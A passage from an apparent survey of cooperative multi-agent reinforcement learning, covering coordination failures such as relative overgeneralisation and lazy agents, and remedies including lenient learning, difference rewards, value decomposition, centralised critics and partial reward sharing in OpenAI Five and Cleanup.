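They also state a theorem, with an informal argument for it, that both kinds of learner almost surely end up at an equilibrium. The theorem requires the learning rate to fall at a suitable pace and the agents to keep trying every action while exploring less and less. But the pair of actions with a payoff of 7 is also an equilibrium, and as exploration fades, the agents become increasingly unlikely to try A at the same time.

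This trap is called relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions over one that does best with the right partner action. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example without penalties, in which the rows of the payoff matrix are (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7). The row averages are 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3, so agents that average their rewards tend towards the joint action with a reward of 7 and miss the one with a reward of 10.

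Wei and Luke note that the trap needs at least three actions per agent. To see why two aren't enough, let the better matching pair have payoff M, the worse one m, and the two mismatches x and y. For both agents' averages to favour the worse pair, y + m would have to exceed M + x, and x + m would have to exceed M + y. Adding these gives m > M, which contradicts M being the better payoff. This is why two pursuers who start out equally likely to choose either gate end up at the better one, while two agents in the climbing game don't reach the payoff of 11.

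### How often learners find the best pair

Claus and Boutilier give no success rate for the climbing game, but in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) found that independent Q-learners reached the payoff of 11 in 16% of 500 trials. Wei and Luke got almost the same rate, with 1,661 successes in 10,000 runs. Both teams had tuned the learners' settings for the best possible results.

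The exploration schedule can matter as much as the payoffs. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners on the penalty game with k at −100, for 3,000 rounds per trial. The temperature started at 5,000, and they multiplied it by a fixed factor after each round:

| Factor per round | Trials that reached 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

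With a factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 after about 80 rounds, so the agents settle on their actions while A and C still look like very poor choices. With 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, which may be why the success rate drops again. Claus and Boutilier had tested factors of 0.9 and 0.99, so their pessimistic result for large penalties is partly due to fast cooling. Slower cooling is not a general remedy, because the schedule has to be tuned for each game, and even a tuned schedule usually failed in the climbing game.

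### Other causes of failure

Relative overgeneralisation is only one reason why independent learners fail to coordinate. Matignon and colleagues identify four others, which often occur together.

A game may have several equally good equilibria, such as the two with a payoff of 10 in the penalty game, and agents that aim for different ones get the penalty k.

Partners also change their behaviour as they learn, so the usual convergence proofs for a single learner don't apply, because they assume that the environment's rules stay fixed.

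Even a partner that has settled on a good action will sometimes explore. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1, that is 19% with two agents and 65% with ten. Exploration can undo a solution that the agents have already found. In one of Wei and Luke's runs, on a version of the climbing game with random payoffs, both agents rated A highest after about 2,000 rounds. By about round 2,500 they had abandoned it for C, and Wei and Luke see no plausible cause except continued exploration.

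Lastly, when rewards are random, an agent that gets a low payoff can't tell whether the cause was chance, its partner's exploration, or a permanent change in its partner's policy.

### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learning

Since the low averages come mostly from a partner's early mistakes, one remedy is an optimistic learner, which remembers only the best payoff each action has earned. In the climbing game, the first agent would value A at 11, B at 7 and C at 5. Matignon and colleagues describe a version by Lauer and Riedmiller, called distributed Q-learning, which also breaks ties by having each agent keep its current action until it finds a better one. The algorithm provably finds the best joint policy if nothing in the environment is random.

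A hysteretic learner takes bad results into account, but slowly. If r is the reward and Q(a) is the estimate for the action taken, the update is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) if r ≥ Q(a),
Q(a) ← Q(a) + β(r − Q(a)) if r < Q(a),

where β is smaller than α. Setting β equal to α gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 0 means that estimates never fall. Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, and let the partner choose at random. The first agent's estimates in the climbing game then hover around 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C. That is enough to put A on top.

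In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) test lenient learners, which keep a separate temperature for each action and lower it a little each time they choose that action. While the temperature is high, the agent is optimistic and usually ignores low rewards for the action. Once the temperature has fallen, the agent learns from nearly every reward. In the climbing game, an average of 992.4 runs in 1,000 ended at the pair of actions with a payoff of 11, and the other 7.6 ended at the pair with a payoff of 7. In the penalty game with k at −10, every run reached a payoff of 10, split almost evenly between the two best pairs.

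Noise is what separates these rules. In a common variant of the climbing game, B and B pays either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimist remembers the 14 and prefers B to A. In a harder variant, every payoff is random. Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on each version, and these are the shares of runs that found the best pair:

| | Fixed payoffs | B and B random | All payoffs random |
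|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

The lenient method here is Wei and Luke's own, but they tuned its competitors separately for each game, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

Panait and colleagues traced how lenient agents recover from the misleading reward of 14 in the harder variant. The agents first value B at about 14, so they choose it often. This lowers B's temperature, so the agents begin to count its zero rewards and their estimate of its value falls. They then try other actions again. A's temperature is still high because they have rarely chosen it, so its high rewards count for more than its penalties, and both agents move to A.

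Lenient agents need to reduce their leniency at the right speed. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) describes this dilemma in longer tasks. Agents that stay lenient keep overestimating actions that paid well by luck, while agents that start averaging payoffs too soon fall back into relative overgeneralisation. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls instead discard whole episodes whose total reward is so low that the agents probably miscoordinated, and average over the rest.

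Independent learners can still succeed. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, present an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge to the best team policies, even though each agent sees only the overall state, its own actions and its own costs. The algorithm evaluates policies on a fast timescale and changes them on a slower one. The shared payoff makes this guarantee possible, but the agents also need a learning rule designed to achieve it.

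### From nine outcomes to larger tasks

Small games make it easier to find out why agents fail, because a researcher can read the whole payoff table, change one number and run the game again. Each round has only one step, so there is also no need to work out which of many earlier actions earned the reward, a form of credit assignment that makes larger team tasks harder. Researchers still use the climbing game for these reasons. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a newer variant of Q-learning, includes it as a test and notes that many algorithms get stuck at safer choices.

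But the −30 was chosen to make the game difficult, so success rates in it don't show how often practical tasks have payoffs like that. The number of agents also affects success. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to larger groups and made one of the payoffs random. Ordinary Q-learners found an optimal combination of actions in 100% of trials with two agents and 98% with three, but only 6% with four and 10% with five.

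Larger tasks can also be easier in one respect, because agents may see what a partner is doing before they commit themselves. In the original climbing game, a joint-action learner sees its partner's choice only after making its own, which is much less useful. Palmer and colleagues built a grid-world version in which two firefighters each pick up one of three pieces of equipment, which they can't exchange, and then meet at a fire. In one layout they choose equipment in view of each other in a shared area, and in the other they choose out of sight. The agents did better when they could watch each other under most learning methods and reward settings, with exceptions including lenient learners in two of the three reward settings. The layouts also differed in more than visibility, but in further trials on a simpler map, Palmer and colleagues found signs that one agent was waiting to see what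 the other took.

Knowing a partner's policy in advance may help in a similar way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the result of one climbing-game run in which the agents' policies are short computer programs. Both programs always play the action that yields a payoff of 11, and comments in each cite the other's commitment to it. A single run is only weak evidence.

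Rankings of learning methods don't carry over reliably from one game to another either. Matignon and colleagues also tested four predators that had to surround a prey on a 7-by-7 grid, with only a coarse view of one another. The optimistic learners, which had solved the fixed-payoff climbing game every time, failed to coordinate. The best average came from WoLF-PHC, a method that changes an agent's policy faster when the agent is doing worse than usual, although it had never found the payoff of 11 in the climbing game. Three of its five runs reached about 100 captures per trial, but the other two had made no captures after 10,000 trials.

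## Experiments in simulated team tasks

In a task that lasts for thousands of steps, one agent can do all the work while its teammate stands idle. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2018) reports this outcome for "several tasks" under a centralised controller, even though the controller had both agents' observations. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such lazy agents as a persistent problem in teams of language models too.

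### How one agent becomes idle

The agents move around small two-dimensional mazes. In Fetch, both start on one side, collect an item from the other side and carry it back. The team earns 3 points for every pickup and 5 for every delivery. After a delivery, either agent can collect the next item. They score most by taking turns, so that one reaches the pickup point as the other gets home. In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of the map and earn a point whenever either reaches its goal at the far end. If they meet in a corridor, one has to back out. In Checkers, the map contains apples and lemons. One agent earns the team 10 points per apple and loses it 10 per lemon, while the other earns or loses 1. The second agent should clear lemons out of the way and leave the apples to the first.

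Fetch on a map with a single corridor is a good place to see how a shared reward can lead to idleness. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow Sunehag and colleagues' explanation:

1. The controller happens to learn a good routine for agent 1 first. Agent 1 makes a round trip every 20 steps and brings in 8 points, or 0.4 points per step.
2. Agent 2 can't fetch yet. As it tries things out, it wanders into the corridor and blocks agent 1. Round trips now take 25 steps, and the team earns 0.32 points per step.
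3. The learning algorithm lowers its estimates for joint actions that send agent 2 into the corridor, so the controller comes to prefer those that keep it out.
4. Agent 2 gets hardly any practice, so it never learns to take turns with agent 1, which could earn the team nearly 0.8 points per step.

Keeping agent 2 motionless is better than letting it move around incompetently, so the algorithm has correctly ranked the two options it has tried. But it has settled on the first option before testing how well the team would do with a competent agent 2.

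The way a controller explores can make this worse. Each agent in these mazes has eight actions, so the controller chooses among 64 pairs. If it explores by occasionally picking a pair at random, it will rarely change agent 2's action alone, because only 7 of the 64 pairs do that. Another 56 change agent 1's action, disrupting the agent that was already doing well.

The controller received every agent's observations, but these held little information. Each agent saw only an area five squares wide and five deep, and different parts of the mazes looked alike. Sunehag and colleagues attribute the lazy agent to this partial view. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that pooling the agents' observations isn't enough, but a controller that saw the whole maze might have done better.

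"Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" compares nine designs on seven tasks: Fetch and Switch on three maps each, plus Checkers. Each design had ten runs of 50,000 episodes per task. Scores are relative to the best design on each task, not raw points. Designs that used value decomposition, which splits the team's expected return into a part for each agent, clearly beat both the ordinary centralised controller and independent learners trained on the team reward.

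### How much of the reward an agent controls

The independent learners had trouble with credit assignment instead. Some arithmetic shows how quickly this gets worse as teams grow.

Suppose the team reward is the sum of n independent contributions,

R = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ,

each with variance σ². The variance of R is nσ², so an agent's own contribution accounts for 1/n of it. That is 50% in a team of two, 11% in a team of nine and 1% in a team of 100. The rest is noise as far as the agent's own learning is concerned.

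Suppose one of an agent's actions is better than another by 0.2 points on average, and the agent's contribution has a standard deviation of 1 whichever it chooses. To reduce the standard error of the comparison to 0.1, the agent needs 200 trials of each action if it receives only its own contribution, but 1,800 if it receives the total for a team of nine. The team reward is still higher on average for the better action, so the agent could identify it with enough trials. In practice it may need more than 1,800, because the other eight agents are also learning and their average contributions drift.

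*Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert) compared reward schemes in a simulated collecting task. Tokens worth between 0 and 1 lie on a grid, and only the first agent to reach a token collects its value. With ten agents on a 10-by-10 grid, agents rewarded for their own tokens did worse than agents moving at random, because they all went for the most valuable tokens. Agents that received the full team reward did better, but they learned slowly and got worse at first. They had more difficulty with 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid.

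Tumer and colleagues call a reward learnable for an agent if it responds strongly to that agent's moves compared with everyone else's. For a reward g, agent i's learnability is

λᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ g‖ / ‖∇₋ᵢ g‖,

where the numerator is the slope of g with respect to the agent's own moves and the denominator is its slope with respect to all the others' moves. If g is a plain sum and every agent's moves matter equally, λᵢ is 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.35 for nine agents and 0.1 for 100. They compare the problem to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees of a large one can hardly tell how their own work affects the share price.

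### Isolating one agent's contribution

A difference reward pays each agent for the difference it made:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)).

Here s is the situation, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is what the other agents did, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as being absent. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises the team reward by the same amount. Subtracting it also removes much of the noise from the other agents.

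Tumer and colleagues give an example with two tokens, worth 10 and 5, and two agents with two moves each. If agent 2 goes left, it reaches the 10 just before agent 1 would have, and the team total is 10. Agent 2's difference reward is 0, since agent 1 would have collected that token anyway. If agent 2 goes right, it collects the 5, the team total is 15, and its difference reward is 5. An agent rewarded only for its own tokens would go left. In the ten-agent experiment, agents trained on difference rewards performed almost optimally.

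The agents no longer strictly share a reward, because each receives a different number. The designer must also calculate what the team would have earned if an agent had acted differently, which requires knowing the reward function or rerunning the simulation.

Value decomposition avoids that requirement. It keeps the single team reward but splits the estimate of future reward into one term per agent:

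Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ),

where hᵢ is the history of what agent i has observed and done. The algorithm compares the sum with the team's results and adjusts all the terms to reduce the error, so nobody has to specify who earned what. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own term, and these choices together maximise the sum. Agent 1's term depends only on agent 1's history, so it is poorly suited to predicting a delivery that happens out of agent 1's sight, and the credit tends to end up in agent 2's term. Sunehag and colleagues saw this in Fetch. As one agent approached the drop point, its term rose sharply while its partner's stayed fairly flat, although the environment paid both of them.

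Even so, value decomposition alone didn't prevent laziness in the one-corridor version of Fetch. The remedy was to give both agents the same network, so that whatever one learned about fetching, the other learned too. Agents learned the task perfectly when they also received a label identifying which of the two they were. The label matters because identical agents can struggle to divide the work, as the earlier taxi example showed. Sharing a network caused problems in Checkers, however, where one agent's rewards were ten times the size of the other's.

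A counterfactual baseline applies the idea of a difference reward to estimates of future reward. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, trains a centralised critic Q and scales each agent's update by the advantage

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_c πᵢ(c | hᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, c)).

The sum is the team's expected return if agent i drew its action c from its usual policy πᵢ and the other agents acted as they actually did. A positive advantage means the agent's action was better than its usual behaviour.

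Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, used the same kind of average but applied it to the immediate reward, which is easier to learn. They tested teams of three, five and eight agents on a 10-by-10 grid, with 30 runs of each method. In one task, agents had to spread out over as many landmarks as there were agents. Their method earned a higher team reward than COMA and plain policy gradients at every team size, although its lead shrank as the grid became crowded. In the other task, predators earned a team bonus for keeping a randomly moving prey within one square. The plain team reward did almost as well as their method, even with eight predators, and COMA did extremely poorly. Castellini and colleagues attributed COMA's poor results to inaccurate estimates from its critic, so a sophisticated method of assigning credit can do worse than the plain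 team reward if it relies on a value that is hard to learn.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" also proves that, when agents see the full state, its method reduces the noise in policy updates without changing their average, though the proof doesn't carry over to agents with partial views. Less noise speeds up learning, but because the average update is the same, this kind of credit assignment does not cure relative overgeneralisation. In the climbing game, if both agents choose at random, the first agent's average counterfactual advantages are −2.9 for A, −2.2 for B and 5.1 for C. The agent therefore still moves towards C, and away from the payoff of 11 that both agents would get by choosing A.

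Value decomposition has the same weakness. The sum of one term per agent that best fits the climbing game's nine payoffs assigns 8.8 to C and C, whose actual payoff is 5, and −9.2 to A and A. A sum can't represent an action that is excellent with one partner action and terrible with another. QMIX, a widely used successor, replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's term rises. This is more flexible, but an agent's ranking of its own actions still can't depend on what its partner is doing at that moment.

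### What a centralised critic adds

Designers often expect a critic that sees everything to teach agents to coordinate. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, on average, it trains them in exactly the same direction as a critic that sees only one agent's history. The result assumes that both critics are accurate. It rests on the identity

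Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ],

which means that agent i's own value for an action is the average of the centralised values over everything its teammates might have seen and done. An agent that acts on its own history can't choose differently according to what its teammates have seen. Its updates therefore average over those possibilities, whichever critic supplies the values.

In the climbing game, a centralised critic learns the entire payoff table, including the 11, but the separate policies have no way of using that information. The first agent's update for A still averages 11, −30 and 0 for as long as its partner chooses at random. Lyu and colleagues ran both kinds of critic 50 times, and with both, the agents settled on C and C, which has a payoff of 5. A centralised controller always found the 11.

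A centralised critic also makes individual updates noisier. In Lyu and colleagues' breakfast game, one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other combinations. If the second agent chooses at random, a critic given only the first agent's action values cereal at 1.5 every time. A centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink. Both average 1.5, but the centralised critic's values vary with the partner's random choices, and so do the first agent's policy updates.

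Many systems use a critic that receives the true state of the environment but not the agents' observations. Lyu and colleagues show that such a critic can push policies in the wrong direction. Their example is Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each round of listening carries a 2-point penalty and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Suppose the agents' policy is to listen twice and then open a door. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, they can expect about 19.9 points from opening the door on the right. But the state-based critic receives only the tiger's position, so its value for another round of listening is −18.2 regardless of what the agents have learned by listening. A critic that receives both the state and the agents' histories avoids this bias.

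Lyu and colleagues found that centralised and separate history-based critics performed about equally well in most of their tasks, including StarCraft battles and a predator–prey chase. The centralised critic did worse in a few. In Dec-Tiger, agents trained with it stopped listening and opened a prearranged door. In a maze called Cleaner, agents earn reward for visiting new squares and should split up along two paths, but with the centralised critic both took the longer one. Lyu and colleagues count this as a case of lazy agents, although the term fits a little loosely because the agent that adds nothing still keeps moving.

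In a box-pushing task used by Lyu and colleagues, two agents must push a heavy box together, for 10 points if it reaches a near target or 100 if it reaches a far one. Teams trained with either history-based critic settled for the near target, while those trained with the state-based critic got the box to the far one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the state-based critic's bias happened to keep the agents from settling for the near target. In a recycling task where the large items needed two agents, none of the critics produced a team that collected them.

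Centralised critics' estimates are easier to learn and to keep up to date as teammates change, an advantage the theorem leaves out because it assumes accurate critics. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off in which centralised critics give more accurate values but noisier policy updates, and suggests that neither kind of critic will be better in every case. A centralised critic can therefore help a team learn, but it adds no incentive to collaborate beyond the shared reward.

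### Teams that needed only the team reward

Simple methods have nevertheless done very well in some demanding tasks. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained StarCraft teams with independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, and in the independent version each agent has its own critic. Each agent controlled one combat unit, saw only what was within range and learned from the team reward. These teams performed as well as teams trained with methods designed specifically for cooperation. In 2022, Yu and colleagues reported similar success for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic. Neither method is designed to estimate what each agent contributed.

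Baker and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable objects. The agents learned to use the objects as tools, and teammates divided the work, although their rewards depended on the team's result. These agents also had a centralised critic. Their opponents kept improving, which may have mattered as much as the shared reward, because a team that settled into a mediocre routine would soon start losing.

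These results show that shared rewards can produce a division of labour and high scores. But Lyu and colleagues point out that the StarCraft tasks require relatively little memory. Distant units rarely affect what an agent should do, so it can often act well on what it currently sees. An agent in Dec-Tiger, by contrast, must gather information and remember it.

More recent comparisons suggest that plain PPO's success wasn't confined to StarCraft:

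- *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) covers a range of fully cooperative tasks. MAPPO was among the four most consistent methods, along with another simple centralised-critic method, a successor to QMIX, and a method that encourages agents to behave differently from one another. Methods designed to improve exploration mostly did worse, and two that had excelled at StarCraft tasks with rare rewards did poorly in most of the others.
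- *VolleyBots* (2025) trains simulated drones to play volleyball. MAPPO and two related methods completed all three cooperative tasks, while QMIX and the method that Lowe and colleagues introduced failed.
- *TABX* (2026) is a battle simulator in which MAPPO and independent PPO both did well in most scenarios. Independent PPO came out ahead in three of them, so the centralised critic didn't reliably help.

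The volleyball result may have little to do with teamwork. The methods that failed all reuse old experience, and *VolleyBots* reports the same pattern for drones trained alone. A team can fail just because the learning algorithm doesn't suit the physics of the task.

Designers don't always trust the team reward on its own, even with these methods. *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots that form temporary coalitions, trains PPO agents on

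rᵢ = r_team + 0.05 · cᵢ,

where cᵢ is a credit for agent i's support. This is a mixed reward, although the individual part is small. For QMIX, the benchmark averages the credits over the team, which keeps the reward shared.

### Which tasks go wrong

Whether one agent can score alone seems an obvious thing to check, since an idle teammate is only possible if somebody else can do the job. But it doesn't separate the successes from the failures:

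| Task | Can one agent score alone? | Result with the plain team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Yes | Well behind value decomposition |
| Collecting tokens | Yes | Slow learning, worse in larger teams |
| Staying near a prey | Yes | Almost as good as difference rewards |
| Spreading over landmarks | In part | Behind difference rewards |
| Pushing a heavy box | No | 10 points instead of 100 |

In the successful task, as in many of Lyu and colleagues' easier ones, an agent's best action hardly depends on its teammates. Castellini and colleagues explain the good result this way, since a predator that learns to find the prey and stay beside it helps the team whatever the other predators do. By contrast, heading for a landmark helps only if no other agent is covering it, picking up a token adds nothing if a teammate would have picked it up, and walking towards the far target helps only if the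 other agent comes too.

Whether an agent can earn reward alone seems to affect how a team fails. In Fetch, the team starts earning reward as soon as one agent becomes competent, and the other can then get in its way. In the box-pushing task, neither agent can earn reward alone, so there is no successful agent for the other to disrupt, but both may settle for the target that is easier to reach together.

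Rare rewards make learning harder in a different way, because the agents may never succeed by chance and so have no success to learn from. In *VolleyBots*, extra rewards for intermediate steps improved results, most of all in the harder version of a task called Set and Spike. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, every method except QMIX failed at one foraging task with three players and two pieces of food. Single agents struggle with rare rewards too, so these failures aren't strong evidence against sharing a reward. Rare rewards don't guarantee failure either, since the plain team reward still worked for the predators, who received nothing unless one of them was next to the prey.

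Team size matters because of the 1/n arithmetic, and Tumer and colleagues found that the team reward did comparatively worse as they added agents. But Sunehag and colleagues found lazy agents in teams of two, while a team of eight predators performed well. Adding agents can also change the task. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compares teams of three and five on the same 10-by-6 grid. Under several methods, including MAPPO and independent Q-learning, agents in the larger team got in each other's way more often per opportunity. Some of this interference is probably due to crowding, which better credit assignment wouldn't remove.

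## Experiments that vary how much reward is shared

A better test of whether a shared reward caused a team's behaviour keeps the task the same and changes only the rule that divides the reward. Comparing different tasks can't show the cause, because the tasks differ in too many other ways.

### Shared and individual rewards in the chase

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* makes this comparison with three pursuers and one evader. The field wraps around at its edges, so the pursuers can't trap the evader in a corner, and a fixed rule steers the evader into the widest gap between them. A capture earns 50 points, and each step without one subtracts 0.1. Under the shared reward, every pursuer receives the sum of all three pursuers' rewards. Under the individual reward, a pursuer earns the 50 points only by making the capture itself.

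The evader's speed is always 1.0. The pursuers begin training at 1.2, fast enough for one of them to catch the evader alone, and slow to 0.4 over 125,000 episodes. In later tests at fixed speeds, pursuers trained on the shared reward maintained their capture rate down to a speed of 0.5. Individually rewarded pursuers had learned nothing better than chasing the evader directly, which stops working at a speed of 1.0, and their capture rate fell quickly from that speed downwards. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021), an earlier paper on the same experiment, also found sophisticated coordination only under the shared reward.

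The task, the learning algorithm and the speeds were the same in both conditions, so this is strong evidence that sharing a reward can cause collaboration. But the comparison doesn't separate two effects of the individual reward. It made the pursuers rivals, since a capture by one earned the others no reward, and it gave each of them fewer successes to learn from.

The successful pursuers divided the work. At a speed of 1.0, one pursuer made most of the captures that involved a single pursuer, because the other two herded the evader towards it. Anyone who only counted captures would mistake the herders for lazy agents. When all three pursuers had to follow the same policy, they shared the captures evenly, but their capture rate fell steeply at speeds below 0.9 because they couldn't take on different roles. At low speeds the team therefore needed both a shared reward and policies that could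 differ.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2018) controlled the amount of sharing with a number called "team spirit". If ρᵢ is the reward that hero i earns itself, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes and τ is team spirit, hero i receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

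Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing. The last column below assumes that the five heroes' earnings vary independently and by the same amount:

| Team spirit | The hero that earned the point gets | Each teammate gets | Variance in a hero's reward due to its own earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |

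OpenAI raised team spirit from 0 to 1 during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a low value early on makes policy updates less noisy, giving heroes a clearer reward for learning to fight individually. The heroes' networks received almost identical observations of the game, so a lack of shared information was not the reason for starting low.

The paper also compares fixed values of team spirit in early training, using a skill rating on which a simple hand-coded player scores 100. A value of 0 was best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 quickly overtook it, and 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. The paper only hypothesises that 1 would be best later in training.

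A second full training run, called Rerun, started at 0.3 and began moving to 0.8 on day 13. The plan was to then raise the value to 1, but Rerun matched the original system's skill first, so full sharing was not needed to reach that level.

However, even with a team spirit of 0, every hero received the 5-point reward for winning and the rewards for destroying enemy buildings, so the heroes' rewards were never entirely individual. Team spirit mostly affected smaller and more frequent rewards, such as those for gold, experience and health. These results support adding individual rewards to a shared one early in training, but they don't show how heroes with purely individual rewards would have played.

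Partial sharing may have its own drawbacks. Rerun's agents got worse when they began using Divine Rapier, an item that enemies or allies can pick up when its owner dies. The original system didn't have this problem, and the paper suggests that this was because OpenAI had added the item only after team spirit reached 1.

### Sharing with a team or with everyone

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied populations made up of several teams. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights, ψ, φ and ω, which add up to 1:

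reward = ψ · (own reward) + φ · (team average) + ω · (population average).

The first test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Twenty-five agents, divided into five teams, were repeatedly paired up to play it. An agent that cooperated gave its partner 5 points and lost 1, 2 or 3 points itself. Each agent could observe its partner's team but not which member of that team it was facing.

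With a cost of 1 and partners equally likely to come from any team, agents that counted only their own reward quickly learned to defect, while those that counted only the population's average reward all learned to cooperate, the best possible outcome. This is an easy case for a fully shared reward, because cooperating adds 4 points to the total whatever the partner does, and the agents don't have to work out a division of labour.

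Agents rewarded only by their team's average reward cooperated with teammates, and nearly all of them cooperated with outsiders too. Their cooperation with outsiders is surprising because, in a single round, it only loses the team a point. Radke and colleagues suggest that good experiences with teammates may have reinforced cooperation in general. If so, imperfect learning helped the population, and better learners might have cooperated less.

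Sharing with everyone was also less robust to a little self-interest. When agents gave a weight of 0.2 to their own reward and the cost was 1, they cooperated more if most of the remaining weight was on the team than if it was on the population. Group size probably explains this. With a weight of 0.8 on the population average, an agent gains 0.8 × 4/25, or about 0.13 points, from cooperating, which is less than the 0.2 it loses. With the same weight on a team of five, it gains 0.64 from cooperating with a teammate.

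### The division of labour in Cleanup

Their second test, Cleanup, is a game in which agents have to take different jobs. Waste builds up in a river, and apples grow in a nearby orchard only if the river is clean enough. Eating an apple earns an agent 1 point, while cleaning earns it nothing directly. Radke and colleagues trained six agents in three teams of two, with 21 different credos and eight runs of each. A credo moves reward between agents without changing the total, so the average scores are comparable:

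| Own / team / population weights | Average reward per agent | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 230.3 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 305.5 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 299.4 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than 2 full-time cleaners, 4 main pickers |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | Lowest of all | Too little cleaning |

Sharing all reward across the population was clearly not the best choice here, because it produced too many cleaners, the opposite of free-riding. Each cleaner received a sixth of a point for every apple the two pickers ate, and Radke and colleagues argue that this steady reward removed the incentive to learn to pick. An apple that a cleaner picked itself would also have earned it only a sixth of a point, which is easy to miss among the rewards from everyone else's apples. With a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, the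 same apple earns it a third of a point. Four agents then learned to pick, and the other two still received enough reward from them to keep cleaning.

High weights on the team average worked for a different reason. A team of two does well if one member cleans and the other picks. Two of the three teams divided the work this way, which gave the population the two cleaners it needed. Agents didn't have to put any weight on their own reward for this to work, since a credo that put all the weight on the team average was also among the best five.

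When the weight on an agent's own reward rose to 0.4, with the rest on its team's reward, the population had too few cleaners. Only one team divided the work properly. In another, the agent that should have cleaned kept trying to pick apples and relied on a cleaner from a different team. Cleaning takes time away from picking and mostly benefits others, so Holmstrom's theorem leads one to expect this kind of shortage.

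The reward averages are better evidence than the details of who did what, because Radke and colleagues took those details from one typical run per credo. In the typical run for the best credo, four pickers collected about 600 apples each, which would give an average reward of 400, well above the reported 305.5. Radke and colleagues also note that earlier work on Cleanup got the highest rewards from full sharing, so their ranking of credos may not hold for other learning algorithms or group sizes.

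### Why some sharing helps and more can hurt

The number of agents sharing a reward seems to matter. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) trained single teams of different sizes, in which every agent received the team's average reward. In their simplest game, agents move between a switch, a reward site and two empty locations. An agent can collect a point at the reward site only if somebody has visited the switch since the last point was collected.

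A lone agent reached only 25.2% of the best possible score, while a team of two reached 66.5%. Random moves made a perfect score impossible. The lone agent had nobody to free-ride on, so its low score must have come from a failure to learn. Visiting the switch earned it nothing at the time, so it never learned the value of going there. When two agents share rewards, an agent at the switch immediately receives half of the point its teammate earns at the reward site, so sharing helped by rewarding a useful action sooner.

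In larger teams, a credit-assignment problem replaced this benefit. Agents came to value all their actions about equally, and spent too much time at the switch and too little collecting. Similarly, in Cleanup, teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river and produced few extra apples.

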